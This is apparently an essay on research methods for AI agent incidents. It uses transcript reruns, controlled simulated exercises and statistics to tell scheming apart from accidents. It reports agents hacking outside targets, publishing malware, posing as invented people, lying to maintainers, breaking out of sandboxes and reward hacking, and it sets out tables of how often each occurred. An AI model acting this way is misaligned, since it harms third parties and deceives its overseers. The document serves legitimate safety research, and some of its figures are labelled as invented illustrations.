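Some agents gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others, which Cotra calls peer altruism. Of all the evidence, this fits the simple reading worst. Suppose there are only two possible explanations: either the agents had come to value the group's success for its own sake, or each wanted only to pass its own exercise. With invented figures, the sacrifices might have a probability of 60% under the first explanation and 5% under the second, a likelihood ratio of 12. Starting odds of 1 to 4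 for the first explanation would then become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

But many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, because they had seen the computed flag. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after writing that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero". An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some settings, so the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. If these facts raise the 5% to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability of group loyalty to 27%.

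One agent had more to lose. It had proposed a risky type of experiment that could help the whole group, and other agents tried it. When its own turn came, it cancelled the experiment minutes before finishing because it judged that the experiment was too likely to spoil its exercise. We would expect this of an agent that put its own exercise first. That priority can still lead to harm, since hundreds of agents may have attacked Hugging Face only to pass a test.

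## What changes when an AI incident can be run again?

Sekhon objected to Skocpol that nobody could rerun eighteenth-century France without its landlords. An AI company can come close to rerunning an incident this way if it has kept the model and a record of what the model read and wrote. It can go back to any moment, change one line, let the model continue from there, and repeat this a hundred times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not do this with the screenshots they collected from X.

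Reruns remove the main difficulty that Seawright found in comparing two cases, which is that they would have differed anyway. When one model continues from one transcript, with and without the changed line, the only other difference is chance, because a model picks its words partly at random. Repetition averages out the chance:

effect of the change = share of runs with the outcome after the change − share without the change

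Researchers can continue from the middle of a real incident, which keeps all its details, including what the model had already done. They can also start a similar exercise from the beginning, which shows how often a model gets into trouble.

### Counting runs and counting actions

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out 122 runs to compare a new hacking exercise with an old one, not to study misbehaviour. Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) places both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions in a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

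| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Affected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the 17 actions with the two is misleading because most of the actions came from one agent pursuing one plan. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project, then invented a second person to praise the change and wrote to the project's maintainers under false names. When someone warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. If both models were equally prone to such actions and each action were independent, Mythos 5 would take at least 17 of the 19 only about once in 600 times. But an agent that has decided to get malicious code accepted is likely to do several of these things, so Lemieux and Abouzeid treat a run and the actions within it as different units.

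Comparing affected runs is fairer than comparing counts of actions. Nine of 43 runs were affected for one model and one of 35 for the other. Two equally prone models would produce a gap at least that wide, in the same direction, about 1.7% of the time. That is still some evidence that the models differ, but the probability is ten times as high as the one calculated from the count of actions.

The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. If all nine Mythos 5 runs had followed from one agent's decision, there would be only one independent event for each model and no evidence that the models differ. Some runs also had faulty instructions. A fair comparison would give every run the same prompt and delete everything an agent had left behind before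 the next one started.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) gives two readings of the episode. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and thinks that talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, points out that similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, who have not managed to get rid of it even though doing so would make them a great deal of money. Both readings fit the 122 runs, but they imply different behaviour once an agent learns that nobody authorised the attack. If agents attack outsiders because they think this is their assignment, learning that it was not authorised should stop them.

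### Changing one line of a transcript

Anthropic tried rerunning its own incidents from their transcripts. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company after recognising that it was real. The researchers went back to the attack in the transcript, added a piece of evidence, and let the model continue.

| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 continued against the company |
|---|---|
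| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In nearly all of the 23%, the model only read pages or data. Information that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behaviour, but information that the attack was unauthorised changed it greatly. This supports Mitchell's reading, at least for this model.

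Mythos 5 behaved differently. It had kept writing that it was in a simulation while it prepared to publish a malicious software package. At the point where it was about to commit, the researchers added technical evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

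If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it would have attacked only in runs where it expressed no doubt. These runs fell from 89% to 12% of the total, so the attack rate should have fallen from 45% to about 6%. It didn't change, which is much stronger evidence against an innocent mistake than anything the model had written about simulations. But when an added line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. The model therefore wasn't indifferent to whether its targets were real, but it seems to have treated any uncertainty about this as permission to go ahead.

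The researchers also inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. A table of incidents cannot show this difference if it records only whether the agents had a rule, as the comparison of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and AISI's incidents did. Timing matters here, as it did for Falleti's local governments, and an agent that read the rule a thousand actions ago may behave very differently from one that has just read it.

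The reruns also undermine the contrast between Opus 4.7 and the internal research model, which looked more careful because it had stopped on recognising a real company. When Anthropic reran the internal model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the original stop was mostly luck. A researcher with only one transcript from each model would have looked for some other reason why one of them stopped.

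The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰). But if a model that has carried on once usually carries on again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Running the whole exercise again

Continuing from the middle of an incident can exaggerate the danger, because the model has already started to misbehave. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises and ran its models through them from the beginning. One exercise was a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and the researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Another gave models ordinary programming work that they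 could finish only by breaking out of a closed environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to break out |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 scored 82%, compared with about 30% for the two newest models and between 21% and 39% for the older models in the table. Mythos 5 is therefore better described as an exception than as the start of a decline. The second column gives better evidence of improvement. It also contradicts Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 did worse than its other released models in every replication, since Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out more often than Mythos 5.

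A third exercise simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. Because the two versions of Opus 4.8 differ mainly in that training, comparing them tests a cause that the investigators at OpenAI could not examine. The result shows that training of this kind can produce such attacks, but not that OpenAI's agents were trained the same way. The simulated break-in was also much easier than the real one.

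Researchers can test a remedy in the same way, whereas historians cannot rerun a country's past under different conditions. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises in which the right response to an impossible task is to give up. On a 1-to-10 scale of how far a model bends evidence to suit itself, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

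### Chimpanzees and scheming

A year before these incidents, researchers at AISI objected to how others were studying scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared the work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", and her trainers thought she had invented a compound. They had no record of how often she made pairs of signs that meant nothing, and she may have been naming the water and then the bird.

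The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He had hoped to show that Nim could form sentences, but the recordings showed that the trainers were prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. Many experiments have no control condition, meaning a version without the supposed cause. Few researchers state a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that their results would have to rule out. In one study of models playing chess, for example, the researchers counted an unexpected move as a possible attempt to confuse the opponent, although a weak player also makes unexpected moves. (Summerfield and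 colleagues accept the same study's finding that OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.)

They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model is told to reach a goal at all costs and then told to shut down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then mention that another is better. If it disobeys the shutdown order in 10% of runs and changes the dessert in 10%, it is probably just inconsistent when its instructions conflict. If it changes the dessert in only 1%, the shutdown result would need another explanation.

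The usual reply is that one well-documented case proves a behaviour possible. The researchers who caught a model concealing an insider trade in a simulated company called their result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how common such behaviour was. AISI similarly calls the behaviour in its own incident "possible, sustained, and new". Showing that a behaviour is possible can be enough to justify a safeguard. If people give agents a billion tasks a year and one in a million goes this way, there will be 1,000 cases a year.

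A single case establishes what an AI agent did, but "scheming" is also a claim about why it did it. Summerfield and colleagues rightly argue that establishing the motive takes repetition. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. Everyone can agree that the call was wrong, but only repetition will show whether the player cheats or made a mistake. The motive is similarly unclear in AISI's worst run. According to passages from AISI's technical report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the agent seems to have attacked a project because it wrongly thought the project was connected to its task, and it is uncertain how far the agent recognised that the people it wrote to were real. The mundane explanation is that it thought it was playing a part in a game.

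Being able to rerun an incident makes most of this dispute unnecessary. The experiments on Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 include control conditions and measure how often the behavior occurs, and the mundane explanation fit the results well for one model and badly for the other. Anthropic's exercises still don't measure how often the same models break a harmless rule when the task is impossible.

### Consistent errors and inconsistent ones

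The theory of misaligned goals implies that a capable system will fail in a consistent way, because it is pursuing something. Theories of accidents fit a system that fails differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this difference into a measurement. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

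Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. For example, if the right answer is 10:

| Answers in four runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The last column shows what they call error-incoherence. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety.

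The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Because harder questions need longer reasoning, the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were again less consistent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

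This is one of the few studies designed to separate the two theories, and its results count modestly against misaligned goal pursuit. One weakness of its measure for this purpose is that it gives variance as a share of total error, not the amount of each kind of error. If a larger model cuts its squared bias from 20 to 2 and its variance from 20 to 8, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although both kinds of error have fallen and the remaining bias could still be the dangerous part.

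The other weakness is that, when applied to harmful actions, the measure doesn't distinguish rare scheming from rare accidents. Suppose we score a run 1 if the model does something severely harmful and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right answer. If the model does harm in a share p of runs, the error is p, the bias squared is p², and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence, which is the share of the error that comes from variance, is then 1 − p. Mythos 5 did harm in 82% of the hacking runs, so its error-incoherence is 18% and its failures were mostly systematic. Mythos 5.1 did harm in 33%, so its error-incoherence is 67%. A model that carried out a careful plot in one run out of 100 would score 99%, and so would a model that blundered at random just as often.

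It is also unclear how far the results extend to agents like those of July 2026, because the tasks were much shorter and each had a known right answer. Although its reasoning about the simulation was poor throughout, Mythos 5 kept to one plan for more than 1,300 actions. It settled on its malicious package around action 67 and published it around action 1,400, after repeatedly failing to get an email address and a phone number.

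### What reruns leave out

In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the models that did severe harm always wrote that something about the situation was fake, and they were right. A model that would never hurt a real person could therefore produce the same 30% as one that readily would. The edited transcripts help tell these possibilities apart for Mythos 5, which went ahead just as often when it admitted that its target might be real. It remains unclear whether Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would harm real people, because they took severely harmful actions only when they wrote that they were in a simulation.

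The exercises also gave the agent an impossible task, and a second AI model, which played everyone the agent met, tried to get it to misbehave. Anthropic warns that these conditions probably raise the rates and that it doesn't know how often they arise in ordinary use. If they arise in one task out of 10,000, a model with a 30% rate would do harm in about three tasks out of 100,000. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates, though it too may depend on how the second model plays its part.

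More runs don't provide more models. Suppose that a company ran each of the eight models in the table 150 times, or 1,200 runs in all. Judging by the spread in the hacking column, two runs by the same model are correlated at about 0.2. By the formula used for the wedding tables, the 1,200 runs would then be worth only about 39 independent ones for a claim about AI models in general:

1,200 / (1 + 149 × 0.2) ≈ 39

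Even that is generous, because all eight models come from one company and share much of their training.

Finally, no experimenter can give a model control of a country's army to see what it does, so Mythos 5.1's 0% result will not reassure someone who expects a dangerous system to behave well until it has real power. Breaking rules in a test refutes the claim that a model is safe. Following them is weaker evidence, because the model may be safe, may have recognised the test, or may have had too little to gain by breaking them.

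### A nested design

In 2005, the political scientist Evan Lieberman proposed a way to combine the two methods, called nested analysis. The researcher first measures many cases and fits a statistical model, then studies a few cases closely, choosing typical ones to check that the cause works as supposed and deviant ones to find out what the model missed. A researcher who studies countries soon runs out of new cases on which to test a revised explanation, but one who studies AI agents can always produce more by running the agents again.

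Suppose that researchers want to know why agents attack outside systems. They give an agent a hacking exercise that is either solvable or impossible, and either forbid attacks on outsiders or say nothing about them. They assign 200 runs to each combination at random, wipe the environment after each run, and count affected runs, not actions. Before starting, they publish what each explanation implies. (All the figures here are invented.)

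| | Agent misreads the scope | Agent puts the task above the rules | Agent errs at random | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, no rule | 15% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Solvable, rule | 0% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Impossible, no rule | 40% | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| Impossible, rule | 1% | 35% | 5% | 12% |

Random error clearly doesn't explain the results, since the rate varies from 1% to 38%. But neither of the other explanations predicted the 12% in the last row. An evaluator who only counted would probably report just that rules cut attacks by two thirds.

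The researchers read transcripts without knowing which condition each came from. They start with typical runs, in which an agent with an impossible task and no rule against attacking attacked, and check that it had first tried the permitted route and given up on it. They then read the 24 deviant runs, in which an agent attacked despite the rule. In 20 of these, more than 500 actions had passed since the agent last read the rule. To interpret that figure, they need to compare it with the 176 runs in which agents obeyed, as Geddes would insist. Only 35 of those runs (20%) had a gap that long, compared with 83% of the deviant runs.

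Perhaps the rule, like the reminder with Mythos 5, has less effect the further back it is in the transcript. But the researchers thought of this after reading the runs, so they need new runs to test it. Another possible explanation is that attacks take a long time to prepare, so agents that attack will have longer transcripts regardless of how they treat the rule.

The researchers therefore write down a new prediction and run the impossible exercise 400 more times. In a random half of the runs, the software repeats the rule every 50 actions. If distance explains the attacks, fewer than 3% of the agents in that half should attack. If the agents put the task above the rules, the rate should stay near 12%, or about 24 attacks in 200 runs. At that rate, five or fewer attacks would occur by chance about once in a million such experiments. If 22 agents attack, the idea about distance is probably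 wrong, and the researchers have 22 more deviant runs to read. If five attack, the researchers should try the repeated rule on a model from another company, in an exercise they have not yet seen.
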